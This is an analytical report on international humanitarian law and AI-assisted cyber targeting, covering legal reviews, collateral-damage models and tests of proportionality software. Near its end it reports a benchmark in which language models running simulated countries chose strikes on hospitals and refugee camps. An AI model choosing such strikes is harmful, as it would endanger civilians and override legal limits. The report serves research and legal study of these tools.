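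Article 48 requires parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, and it does not mention attacks. Biggio and Kastelic initially accept that this limit applies to operations below the threshold of an attack. Yet they say of their data-deletion scenario that, on the narrow view, the rules on distinction would not restrict the operation, and only constant care and possibly some special protections would apply. This leaves it unclear whether a force may aim such an operation at a civilian database. American officials have added that an operation that seizes or destroys enemy property without being an attack must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war.

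Most offensive cyber operations probably take place outside armed conflict, an assumption that Pouw and Pijpers call reasonable but that secrecy makes hard to test. Human rights law and other peacetime rules govern those operations instead. A screening tool built around Article 52 would then apply the wrong legal test, since an army's server is not a lawful target in peacetime merely because it would be a military objective in war.

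### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

Two officers, Pouw and Pijpers, sort the difficulties into three layers. The law uses abstract terms, such as "excessive" and "feasible", that are hard to apply with any technology. Cyberspace adds intangible effects, shared infrastructure and concealed identities. AI adds opaque reasoning, sensitivity to bad data and the temptation to over-rely on a machine. Because these AI problems also affect drone strikes, they think it may be imprecise to call AI in cyber operations uniquely difficult. They do not deny that the combination tests the law. They left the details to a book chapter that was still forthcoming in July 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026).

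Pouw and Pijpers give an example in which two allied states, A and B, use the same AI-driven malware against their enemy's networks. The malware finds and exploits targets without human intervention, disables several military systems, and severely affects civilians through connected systems. Public support for the war collapses. State A considers the operation an attack and has to assess it under Articles 51, 52 and 57(2). State B considers it an ordinary military operation and accepts only the duty of constant care. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this difference could encourage states to design damaging operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

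The example supports their claim about where the problem starts. A and B would still disagree if human programmers had written ordinary malware with the same effects, because their dispute is about the meaning of "attack". Bobenrieth's panel also found that AI makes a difference of degree, not of kind, and most of the conclusions from Klonowska's workshop agree. This agreement is not strong independent confirmation, because Pouw and Pijpers co-organised the workshop. Some participants also objected that AI is changing too quickly for a settled conclusion.

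But the claim is less convincing for verification. An officer who doubts an AI assessment of a bridge can ask for a new photograph, and an analyst who works out a server's function without AI at least knows which inferences were shaky. An officer given an AI assessment of a server may have neither an independent view of the target nor a clear account of the reasoning, so the combination of AI and cyberspace makes verification harder than either does alone. Even when the target is physical, someone still has to check it, and at Minab nobody did so in time.

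### Whether the existing rules are enough

Novotny says that existing military rules already address worries about civilian systems. Wolf reports a similar claim from Israel about physical targeting, that its forces verify targets the same way they would without AI. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes further stages of evaluation, in which legal advisers check the facts and whether a proposed attack is lawful.

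Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that such tools do more than assist people. They examine the reported Israeli use of AI since October 2023 and argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They also argue that speed, system errors and cognitive biases can distort oversight.

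Their evidence concerns physical strikes. Wolf notes that observers dispute the accuracy of the best-known account of Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people. According to that account, operators checked only that a proposed target was male. If so, they fell far short of doing everything feasible to verify the target. In the official account, the law was applied through a much fuller review.

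Dorsey and Bo's argument does not depend entirely on which account is right. Legal review at the end of the process can cover only the targets that reach it, not the rejected alternatives, which matter for choosing the least harmful target. Novotny may well be right that the rules cover AI-assisted planning, but he would also need to show that staff can follow them at the speed the software allows.

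AI could also make compliance easier. An ICRC report records the argument that decision-support tools can reduce risks to civilians by analysing more information more quickly. If a staff had a reliable tool that could find every business sharing storage with the booking server, and didn't use it, they would struggle to claim they had taken all feasible precautions.

### Does planning software need a legal review?

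When a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A ranking tool is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but the words "means or method" are broader.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, relies on a definition of "means" that includes equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. He concludes that Lavender qualifies because it informs targeting, even though people make the final decision. A tool that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. By that reasoning, software that ranks servers or generates attack paths needs a legal review. A general-purpose language model is harder to classify, because people may use the same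 product to write meeting notes and target folders. The ICRC also wants reviews of AI used in military decision-making where it affects how forces use weapons.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but does not accept Article 36 as customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. Bobenrieth points out that the US manual does not treat all cyber capabilities as weapons, so some may not get the same review. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also does not cover tools that recommend targets or rank courses of action, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Cyber Command may still review its planning software, but reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews,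 although more than 170 have joined the Protocol.

The answer could change if the staff connected their ranking tool to an agent that automatically acted against the top target. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a missile to engaging it. The tool and agent would form a similar chain, so even a state that reviews only weapon systems would have good reason to examine both.

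Buchan would require a new legal review after a material change, but not continuous review. Changing defensive software so that it pursues an enemy into foreign networks would be such a change. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside a ranking tool would be one, since the tool's official function stays the same but its recommendations may differ. A state could decide by testing the old and new models on the same candidates and repeating the legal review if the shortlist changed substantially.

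Reviewers would have to consider more than whether ranking targets is lawful, because almost any ranking tool would pass that test. They can attach conditions to a system's use, and could require this one to show, beside each recommended target, any other candidate that offers a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians. The message server would then have appeared next to the booking server, even though it ranked 31st.

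## How can planners estimate the harm to civilians?

Before choosing between the booking server and the message server, the commander needs a forecast of what civilians would lose in each case. Armed forces have a mature method for forecasting civilian harm from bombs. For cyber operations, the published material consists of academic prototypes, checklists and an equation from economics, and hardly anyone has compared these with the results of a real operation.

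### Why the method works for bombs

*What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2016) describes the American method as five steps. Planners identify the target, check whether protected people or objects are within range, estimate the collateral damage, look for another weapon that would achieve the same effect with less damage, and weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025), a systematic review, reports that the method is so well established that the US armed forces can teach and certify an analyst in a five-day course.

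Suppose the coalition bombs the rail bridge with a weapon that is dangerous out to 200 metres. An analyst draws that circle on the map and finds a signal cabin inside it, 150 metres from the bridge, and a clinic outside it, at 350 metres. A weapon with half the radius would cover a quarter of the area and would not reach the cabin. The circle is fairly reliable because its size depends mostly on the weapon, whose effects engineers can measure on a test range. Analysts can still be wrong about who is inside it. At Minab the building was misidentified, so a perfect estimate of the blast radius would not have helped.

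Planners can't draw such a circle around the booking server, because the harm from disabling it depends on who relies on it. That depends on the enemy's network, not the coalition's code, so the same code could hurt nobody on one server and stop grain deliveries on another.

A cyber attack may look gentler than bombing but need much more intelligence before anyone can justify it. *A Collateral Effects Estimate Process for the Canadian Armed Forces* (Bellemore, 2020) gives the example of an enemy air defence system. To bomb its command posts, planners estimate the damage from the size of the target and the type of munition. To switch off the same posts through the network, they also need to know how equipment bought over several generations fits together, and whether its software or connections also serve civilians, neutral countries or their own side. Bellemore wrote the paper as a student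 at a staff college, so it is not Canadian policy.

### Three difficulties in adapting it

In *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (2017), Romanosky and Goldman set out to adapt the American method to cyber operations and identified three difficulties, the most significant of which is scope. The existing method counts only physical harm, so it might not count the deletion of a company's entire customer database. Romanosky and Goldman argue that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage. Governments disagree about the legal status of such damage, so a staff could list it separately and let each country's lawyers decide how to treat it.

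The second difficulty is predicting an operation's effects with confidence. In 2008 the Pentagon took down an online forum that extremists in Iraq were using, and inadvertently caused internet outages in Saudi Arabia and Texas. Networks are man-made, so their behavior is predictable in theory, but Romanosky and Goldman ask whether anyone could have foreseen these outages, and whether mapping a network thoroughly enough to do so is feasible before most operations, given the intelligence resources required.

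The third concerns police operations, such as shutting down botnets (networks of hijacked computers), for which they found no public discussion of any method. This also matters to soldiers, because a method tied to the law of war would not cover their peacetime operations.

Larsson calls their model simple and robust, but points out that one of its steps requires planners to make a "new estimate of the range of collateral effects" on data and systems. Making that estimate takes a far larger model. The adaptation therefore helps staff organise the work, but they still need a way to produce the estimate.

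### Mapping what depends on a target

An analyst can start by identifying which services use the system. For example, the grain distributor keeps its orders on the booking server's storage. The analyst can then find out how long those services can run without the system. A 36-hour outage may not harm civilians if bakeries hold 48 hours of flour, but bakeries with only 24 hours of flour would go without for 12 hours. The distributor might close that gap by taking orders by telephone, perhaps at half the usual volume. The analyst can also examine how the failure spreads, since a delivery missed on Tuesday can close a bakery on Wednesday, after the server has come back.

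These answers affect one another. A hospital with 24 hours of generator fuel can get through a two-day power cut if a tanker arrives on the first day. If the same power cut stops the pumps at the fuel depot, no tanker comes and the generator runs out after 24 hours. An analyst who studied the generator and the depot separately could easily miss this.

*Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* (Maathuis, Pieters and Van Den Berg, 2019), an earlier paper by the Dutch team behind the fuzzy-logic prototype, presents a form for recording such findings. Staff using it enter each kind of harm with the asset it would affect, its duration, spread, severity and probability. Duration runs from under an hour to three years, and spread has five grades, from the target alone to the whole world. The distributor's entry might be "late deliveries, one day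 to a week, national, minor, 25 to 50 per cent". The form also covers "military disadvantage", meaning unintended harm to allies, neutrals or the force itself.

The team interviewed 18 commanders, took part in two exercises, and had 13 military experts review the method on an invented case. Experts can judge whether a form covers the right subjects, but their approval is not evidence that completed forms predict real outcomes.

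### The inoperability model, worked for power and a hospital

A form lists harms one at a time, so it is a poor tool for following a failure from one service to the next and back again. For that, researchers often use the inoperability input-output model, which Haimes and Jiang adapted from the economist Wassily Leontief's work on how industries supply one another. Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, in *Modeling Interdependencies of Critical Infrastructures After Hurricane Sandy*, applied it to New York's infrastructure. The equation is

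*q* = *Aq* + *c*

The list *q* gives each system's inoperability, the share of its normal service it has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (not working at all). The list *c* gives the losses that an operation or accident causes directly. The entry in row *i*, column *j* of the dependency table *A* is the fraction of system *j*'s loss that passes to system *i*. Each system's total loss is thus its direct loss plus the losses passed to it from other systems.

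*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives a step-by-step version in which losses pass around the network until they settle. They settle if the feedback is weak enough to die away, and the result is *q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Suppose an operation directly removes 20 per cent of a town's power. The hospital's dependence on power is 0.5. There is also a feedback of 0.1, because the hospital runs a small plant that supplies electricity to the grid. If *p* is the power lost and *h* the hospital service lost, then

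*p* = 0.2 + 0.1*h*
*h* = 0.5*p*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *p* = 0.2 + 0.05*p*, so *p* = 0.2 / 0.95, or about 21.1 per cent. The hospital loses half of that, about 10.5 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Hospital's dependence on power | Feedback to the grid | Power lost | Hospital service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 21.1% | 10.5% |
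| 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 21.7% | 17.4% |

Doubling the feedback adds only 0.6 percentage points to the hospital's loss, but raising the hospital's dependence on power from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the loss by about two-thirds. An analyst with limited time should therefore examine the hospital's generators and wiring first. A commander who sees only "10.5 per cent" would not know that the figure depends on a guessed value of 0.5.

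Good values for *A* are hard to find. Economists calculate them from national accounts, as *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) does for power cuts. In that calculation, each entry is the share of one sector's output that another sector buys, so the model traces losses upstream, from customers to their suppliers. A hospital sells almost nothing to a power company, so a planner who copied these values would put the hospital's dependence on power close to zero and wrongly conclude that it was safe from a power cut.

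*An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) cites a further objection by Dietzenbacher and Miller that the inoperability model is ordinary input-output analysis with each loss divided by normal output. If they are right, the new notation is convenient but adds no information about which sectors depend on which.

The equation also assumes that losses pass on in fixed proportion. If the operation cut off all the power, the model would give a power loss of 105 per cent, which is impossible, and a hospital loss of 53 per cent. A real hospital might keep almost all its capacity until its fuel ran out, and then lose most of it. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes another family of economic models that can capture substitution and non-proportional effects, though it uses the inoperability model for its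 own analysis. *IIVA* (2022) simulates failures spreading between infrastructures over several days, in best, average and worst cases, and then varies the assumed strength of the links. Such a range would be more useful to a commander than a single percentage.

Even an accurate percentage of lost service does not show how many people would be harmed. One hospital might lose 17.4 per cent of its service by postponing routine operations, with no lasting harm to anyone, while another might lose 5 per cent in intensive care and have patients die as a result. The commander could not work out the expected harm from *q* alone, so the staff also need to know which wards would be affected, for how long, how many patients are in them, and how much extra risk each patient would face. If ten patients each faced an extra 5 per cent risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be 0.5.

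Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, tried the model for planning national resilience. It found that a version tracking losses over time gave insights that would be hard to get otherwise, and it recommended building a database of dependency tables. A government can fill in these tables for its own country by asking hospitals and utilities, but a staff planning against an enemy has to rely on intelligence.

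### Stuxnet, NotPetya and the spread of code

The direct losses discussed so far occurred where the planners intended. Malware that copies itself can also cause direct losses in places the planners did not choose, and the two best-known cases had very different outcomes.

According to *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013), Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz, should have deleted itself from a USB drive after three infections and removed itself altogether after 21 days, but neither limit worked, and it reached several countries. Its damaging part stayed inert on machines that did not match a narrow description of the target's equipment, but the owners of those machines still had to pay to remove Stuxnet.

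NotPetya, released in 2017, did its damage as it spread. The usual estimates are that it cost $10 billion and affected 65 countries. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* repeats these figures but argues that analysts rely far too heavily on this one case. Larsson classes NotPetya as an attack that directly targeted civilians for military gain. If so, much of the $10 billion was not collateral damage in the strict sense, and the figure is a poor guide to how much harm a force should expect to cause when it tries to limit harm.

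Analysts disagree about how much weight planners should give such cases. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* replies to Joshua Rovner, who concluded from empirical work with Tyler Moore that fear of "extensive and lasting collateral damage" need not deter officials from cyber operations. The reply calls the data welcome but objects that much of this field is hidden from public view and that incomplete numbers mislead. Rovner may well be right about the average operation, but an average is little help to staff who need to estimate the harm from disabling a particular server.

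Robert Fanelli of US Cyber Command and Gregory Conti of West Point proposed a way to judge whether an operation is contained, in NATO CCD COE's *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*. Staff first list the likely effects by severity and persistence. The most severe effects act directly on people or equipment, the next disrupt equipment through the systems that control it, and the mildest affect only information. Each effect may be permanent, temporary or transient, where a transient effect is one that passes with little effort by the victim.

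A second table lists what the operation can check before it causes an effect: where a system is, what it does and whose it is. It also lists how people can stop or redirect the operation. The staff then judge whether the checks are strict enough, since more severe effects require stricter checks. Fanelli and Conti propose that commanders reject any risk from code that they would reject from an air strike.

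When Fanelli and Conti applied the method to Stuxnet, they judged that it spread rather indiscriminately but that its damaging effects were well aimed. They concluded that the possible collateral damage was proportionate, assuming an armed conflict existed, a question they left to others. Nearly all the checks they found in Stuxnet concerned what the equipment did, and none concerned who owned it.

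Fanelli and Conti's reading of the code was fair, but they made it after security companies had analysed Stuxnet. A commander approving it beforehand would have had to trust limits on copying that didn't work. Raymond and colleagues agree that Stuxnet's controls minimised the damage, but this is not independent support because Fanelli and Conti co-wrote that paper. Larsson describes the civilian impact of Stuxnet's spread as considerable. They disagree partly because Larsson counts any unintended damage, which would include the cost of cleaning up infected computers.

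Checking that the code has reached its intended target limits which machines it acts on, but doesn't protect the people who depend on those machines, a problem the Stuxnet case doesn't show. The coalition's software could correctly confirm that it had reached the right booking server, and the grain distributor would still lose its orders.

### What AI could add

Analysts can easily include documented dependencies. Software might find undocumented ones by comparing network traffic, contracts and reports of past outages. For example, it could detect that a pharmacy wholesaler stops sending orders whenever a certain storage system is down for maintenance. A language model could search far more documents for such clues than a planning staff could read in nine days. Larsson found too few papers on AI to draw general conclusions, so these benefits are plausible but not yet demonstrated.

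Traffic is also a better guide to whether two systems communicate than to what happens when they can't. A hospital may send large backups every night to a storage system it could do without for a week, but only a few small queries a day to a drug allergy database it needs badly. A model that ranked dependencies by traffic volume would wrongly place the storage system above the database. An emergency fallback may carry no traffic until there is an emergency, so software that relies on ordinary traffic would miss it.

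Software can also run many scenarios. If analysts believe that the hospital's dependence on power is between 0.5 and 0.8, a program can try ten thousand values in that range and plot the results, which will all fall between 10.5 and 17.4 per cent. The plot adds no information about the hospital beyond the analysts' original range. If the hospital has installed new generators and its true dependence is 0.1, it would lose only about 2 per cent, and all ten thousand runs would be wrong. Repeated runs are much more useful for finding which link to investigate, or for identifying combinations such as the hospital and the fuel depot.

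Larsson warns that people may make the real judgement when they enter the data. If an experienced officer has already coded an operation's potential for collateral damage as high, medium or low, a simple lookup table could produce the result, but the commander may trust it more because it came from advanced technology. Larsson was discussing earlier prototypes, but the warning applies equally to a newer one.

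*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) covers operations in which the target is an AI system. The model is an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things, properties and relationships to which a computer can apply logical rules. It describes harm by time (how long), space (how far) and force (what kind of effect), and by severity and probability. One rule flags a risk of collateral damage if the target's data scores 0.5 or less for quality and somebody has entered collateral damage as an expected effect. Another calls for mitigation if the probability of harm is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe".

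They demonstrate the rules on one invented case, a malware operation against an enemy's AI decision-support system that shares infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. The data scores 0.45 because the enemy has labelled it badly and may not have kept civilian and military records apart. The probability of harm is 0.81 and the harm is rated severe, so both rules apply. The suggested mitigation is to delay the malware until the civilian systems can be temporarily separated.

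A reviewer can trace which entries led to each warning, which is an advantage over a model trained on examples. But the first rule can't be used to identify a harm that nobody has entered, and Maathuis and Cools do not explain how a staff would measure the quality of an enemy's data to two decimal places. If the staff had put the probability at 0.74, the second rule would not have applied, though the legal duty to minimise civilian harm has no such threshold. The mitigation is also doubtful, because the hospitals share the enemy's infrastructure and the attacker could hardly separate them without revealing the operation. The case shows that the rules work as written, but the model has not yet been tested in a real operation.

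### No-strike lists and limits on spread

Planners can reduce some harm without forecasting it precisely. A no-strike list removes protected sites and systems from consideration, and checking it resembles the second step of the method for bombs, where planners look for protected objects within range. The entries can be places when the list is for bombs, but a cyber list that names only a hospital's own network would allow an operation against the company that stores the hospital's records. Planners could make a better list by starting with each protected service and adding every system it relies on, directly or indirectly.

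Such a list needs constant upkeep because a business like the pharmacy wholesaler can move its data at any time. It could also grow to cover nearly everything, since hospitals, armies and bakeries often use the same large suppliers. In that case, the staff could put the shared suppliers on the restricted list instead, with conditions such as a maximum outage shorter than the hospital's reserves would last.

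Designers can keep code from acting outside its target by preventing it from copying itself, making it expire, or requiring a person's approval before it does any damage. Self-copying is risky even when the target is lawful. *Scenario 28*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, describes malware that spreads by itself towards an enemy command system. The exercise also involves a state outside the conflict.

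Designers have to test these limits, because they often fail. The Morris Worm of 1988 was meant to avoid computers it had already infected, but it spread much faster than its author expected and slowed down much of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Stuxnet's limits on copying also failed, in 2010. Raymond and colleagues add that such controls are only as good as the intelligence behind them. The commander's condition that operators must be able to restore the booking server within an hour limits how long the outage lasts even if the dependency map is wrong, but only while the operators still have access to the server.

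### Why so few estimates are checked

Larsson searched five databases and found 74 relevant papers among 716 results. They fell into six groups (law, targeting, ethics, economics, estimation and classification), and only seven papers covered more than one. None combined target planning with an estimate of the financial cost to civilians. Researchers did not agree on what collateral damage means. They had proposed three classifications of its causes, the most recent of which had never been applied to a real cyber operation. Few if any of the proposed estimation models had been tested in simulations or on real data.

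The search covered only published work in English, and armed forces probably have better methods that are classified. But secrecy is one reason to doubt how well those methods have been tested. Analysts can photograph the crater after an air strike, but the people who know how many deliveries a cyber operation stopped are in the enemy's country and have every reason to hide or inflate the figure. Bellemore adds that second- and third-order effects can take time to appear, so a check the day after would miss some of them. When a high estimate persuades a commander to drop an option, nobody learns whether the estimate was right.

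Larsson recommends assessing collateral damage after every cyber operation, as is already routine for physical attacks, and notes that researchers have barely begun to use the open datasets of past cyber operations. Planners can also use data from storms and blackouts, which show how long hospitals last without power and don't need to be classified. The comparison is imperfect because a hurricane also blocks roads and injures people, while a cyber operation might stop one service and leave everything else working.

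In the river crossing, the staff could record their forecast before the operation, such as 30 to 50 late grain deliveries and no bakery closures. The analysts who count troop trains afterwards could also count deliveries, then check again two weeks later for slower effects. If 200 deliveries were late, the next commander should be told before relying on the same model.

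## Can software assess proportionality?

In the river crossing, the coalition's staff expect that disabling the booking server would make 30 to 50 grain deliveries late and delay the enemy's reserves by 36 hours. The commander has to decide whether the civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Researchers have built several programs that give an answer, but no published test shows any of them working on a real decision.

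"Proportionality assessment" can refer to three tasks that need different kinds of evidence. The first is estimating harm, a forecast that analysts can later compare with what happened. The second is flagging clear violations, which are plans that no competent lawyer would defend, such as a strike aimed at a refugee camp. The third is deciding whether the expected harm is excessive, a judgement that later events cannot prove right. A program could do the first two tasks well and still be no guide to the third.

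### A model that returns a verdict

In 2020, Maathuis and colleagues published a fuzzy-logic prototype that covers the whole process of assessing proportionality in cyber operations. Staff describe a planned operation, and the model returns either "disproportional" or "not disproportional".

In ordinary logic, a statement is true or false. If a rule defined high damage as more than 100 late deliveries, then 101 would be high and 100 would not. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so 100 and 101 late deliveries might both count as high to a degree of about 0.5. This degree describes how well the word "high" fits a known amount of damage, whereas a probability of 0.5 would express uncertainty about whether the damage will be high.

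The model has three layers, each with its own rules written in words.

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | Estimate the effects on the target and on others |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Classify the effects as military advantage, military disadvantage or collateral damage |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Return the verdict |

The inputs to the first layer include the aim of the operation, the strength of the target's defences and whether the target is connected to civilian systems. The second layer uses the seven results and whether the operation will achieve its objective. The third layer uses only the size of the military advantage, the size of the collateral damage, and whether each affects people or things. It ignores military disadvantage, such as harm to allies.

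Under one of the published rules in the third layer, an operation is disproportional if its military advantage is low, its collateral damage is high, and both concern things and not people. Few lawyers would object to that, but rules for the middle of the scale are much harder to write. With five grades of advantage, five grades of damage and two kinds of effect for each, there are 100 possible combinations (5 × 5 × 2 × 2), and the people who write the rules have to choose a verdict for each. They therefore make the proportionality judgement before they know anything about the operation.

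### From a damage score of 0.40 to a verdict

The third layer scores collateral damage from 0 to 1 and divides the scale into five overlapping grades, from No to Very High. Each grade is a triangle. The degree to which a score belongs to it rises in a straight line from 0 at the left corner to 1 at the peak, then falls to 0 at the right corner. For a score *x*, a left corner *l*, a peak *m* and a right corner *r*, the degree is

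μ(*x*) = max(0, min((*x* − *l*)/(*m* − *l*), (*r* − *x*)/(*r* − *m*)))

Low has its corners at 0.19 and 0.43 and its peak at 0.31. Medium has its corners at 0.37 and 0.61 and its peak at 0.49. A score of 0.40 is on the falling side of Low and the rising side of Medium, so

Low: (0.43 − 0.40)/0.12 = 0.25

Medium: (0.40 − 0.37)/0.12 = 0.25

The damage is Low to degree 0.25 and Medium to degree 0.25.

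The model then calculates how strongly each rule applies. When a rule joins several conditions with "and", the usual method is to take the lowest of their degrees. Maathuis and colleagues print only some of their rules, so the two used here are invented. Under the first, medium advantage with low damage is not disproportional, and under the second, medium advantage with medium damage is disproportional. Suppose the advantage scores 0.49, the peak of Medium, and both effects clearly concern things. The damage score is then the weakest match in each rule, so both rules apply to degree 0.25.

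The model also represents the two verdicts as triangles, one running from 0 to 0.5 and the other from 0.5 to 1. It cuts off each triangle at a height that matches how strongly its rule applies, then finds the balance point of the combined shape. This table shows the result for three damage scores.

| Damage score | Low | Medium | Balance point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.43 | Not disproportional |
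| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | On the boundary |
| 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.57 | Disproportional |

A change of 0.02 in the damage score reverses the advice. Any tool that must choose between two answers has a boundary, but no staff can estimate civilian harm that precisely. The rules affect the advice even more. If whoever wrote the second rule had decided that medium damage was acceptable for a medium advantage, all three scores would have produced "not disproportional". Fuzzy logic lets a score count as partly "low" and partly "medium", but it can't determine how much harm a given advantage justifies.

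The model also puts categories on a numerical scale, which can hide predicted injuries. For effects on bystanders, "injury or loss of life" peaks at about 0.17, "degrade" at 0.50 and "delete" at 0.83. If one rule predicted injuries and another predicted deleted data, and both applied equally, their balance point would be 0.50. The next layer would classify that as "degrade", and the assessment would no longer include the injuries. The published description does not rule this out.

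### Four experts and two invented cases

To design their model, Maathuis and colleagues interviewed forty military commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States in 2016 and 2017 about what they would need from an assessment and how they would deal with excessive damage or missing information. They also studied five past operations, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. The interviews and case studies are a good basis for choosing what the model should consider, but they don't show that the finished model works.

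For the test, four military-technical experts judged two invented cases in a one-day focus group in April 2019. In the first, terrorists plan to fly a drone carrying 3 kilograms of explosive at a president speaking in a city centre. A coalition can use malware to make the drone fly at random, so it will probably miss the president but may come down on someone else. Three of the experts judged the operation disproportional, which matched the model's result, and one judged it proportional.

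In the second case, terrorists have loaded a cargo ship with chemical agents and need to refuel it. The coalition can stop them by taking the port's civilian fuel pumps offline for a while. All four experts and the model judged this proportional.

The researchers report an accuracy of 75 per cent for the first case and 100 per cent for the second. These figures are the shares of experts who agreed with the model. The model matched the majority in both cases, which would happen a quarter of the time by tossing a coin for each.

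The experts also supplied the model's inputs, so their agreement with the model is weak validation. An expert who thinks the drone operation is reckless will probably enter a high chance of civilian deaths, and the model will tend to return that expert's own verdict. A stronger test would have one group estimate the inputs and another group independently judge the cases.

The researchers also tested only the version they call operational, which counts effects such as lost privacy and damaged reputations. They did not test their narrower legal version, which excludes those effects and psychological harm. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about the version closest to the legal rule.

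When the researchers asked how to reduce the harm, the experts suggested options that were better than either verdict. For the drone, these were taking full control and landing it somewhere safe, or moving the president's speech. For the ship, they suggested sending a boarding party. The law requires planners to look for feasible precautions like these, but the model can assess only the operation that the staff enter. A verdict of "proportional" could discourage planners from looking for a less harmful option.

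### Two later models

*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) combines fuzzy logic with a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples. The network learns the shape of each grade from data, so the shapes don't all have to be set by hand. The paper presents four variants, which differ in the number of possible verdicts and in whether they count psychological harm.

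| Possible verdicts | Psychological harm counted? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0.72 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 4 | No | 0.61 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.68 |

The researchers don't describe the training or test data, so it is unclear how many cases they used or who decided the correct answers. Without that information, the best score, 0.72, is hard to interpret. If 72 per cent of the test cases were proportional, a program that always answered "proportional" would do equally well. If the correct answers came from an earlier model's rules, the network may only have learned to imitate those rules. The differences between the four variants could also be due to chance.

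Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and an AI system learning from each other as they assess an operation. The simulation tracks six quantities: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the human's trust, the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. Each changes according to an equation. The AI's authority, for example, changes at the rate

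0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

With starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to rise.

The invented operation would disable a coastal city's air-defence servers for 60 minutes to let aircraft enter, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping control. Trust rises for the first half hour and then collapses, and the AI loses its authority. The "proportionality score" is positive for only 44 per cent of the period, so Maathuis and Cools conclude that the commander should delay, abandon or replan the attack.

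Their advice to wait may be sensible, but the calculation represents the legal rule poorly. In the simulation, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls when the planner stops trusting the software, even though the enemy's air defences haven't changed. Under the law, the relevant advantage is the one the commander anticipates from the attack. The law also has no test based on the share of an hour for which a score stays above zero.

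No human planners took part in the simulation, and the researchers set all the starting values themselves. Neither this simulation nor the neural-fuzzy model was tested on real targeting decisions. The simulation could still serve its main purpose of helping researchers think about how trust and workload affect a planning team.

### Estimating the harm

Researchers can test forecasting more directly than any other part of the assessment, but hardly anyone has compared cyber harm estimates with real outcomes. The evidence therefore supports using dependency models to organise an estimate and explore what would change it. It gives little reason to trust the exact figure.

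Military advantage must also be forecast, and commanders have less help with it. Maathuis and colleagues found that commanders estimate advantage by judgement, with advice from their staff, while intelligence personnel use a formal method for collateral damage. One interviewee said that estimating advantage depended on "the feeling of knowing the opponent". Better software for estimating harm would not make the estimate of advantage any more certain, so a commander could be comparing a detailed forecast of grain deliveries with a guess about troop trains.

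### Flagging clear violations

Language models are attractive for this task because they can read a plan written in ordinary prose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. However, the requests were openly unlawful, and planners are unlikely to write that a real plan targets civilians.

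Models also do well on tests of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules, and the best scored 95.4 per cent. One question describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly by choosing the statement of the proportionality rule, without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

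Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones* benchmark tested how language models behave when they choose targets themselves. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each of the three models ran 30 simulations, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

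| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
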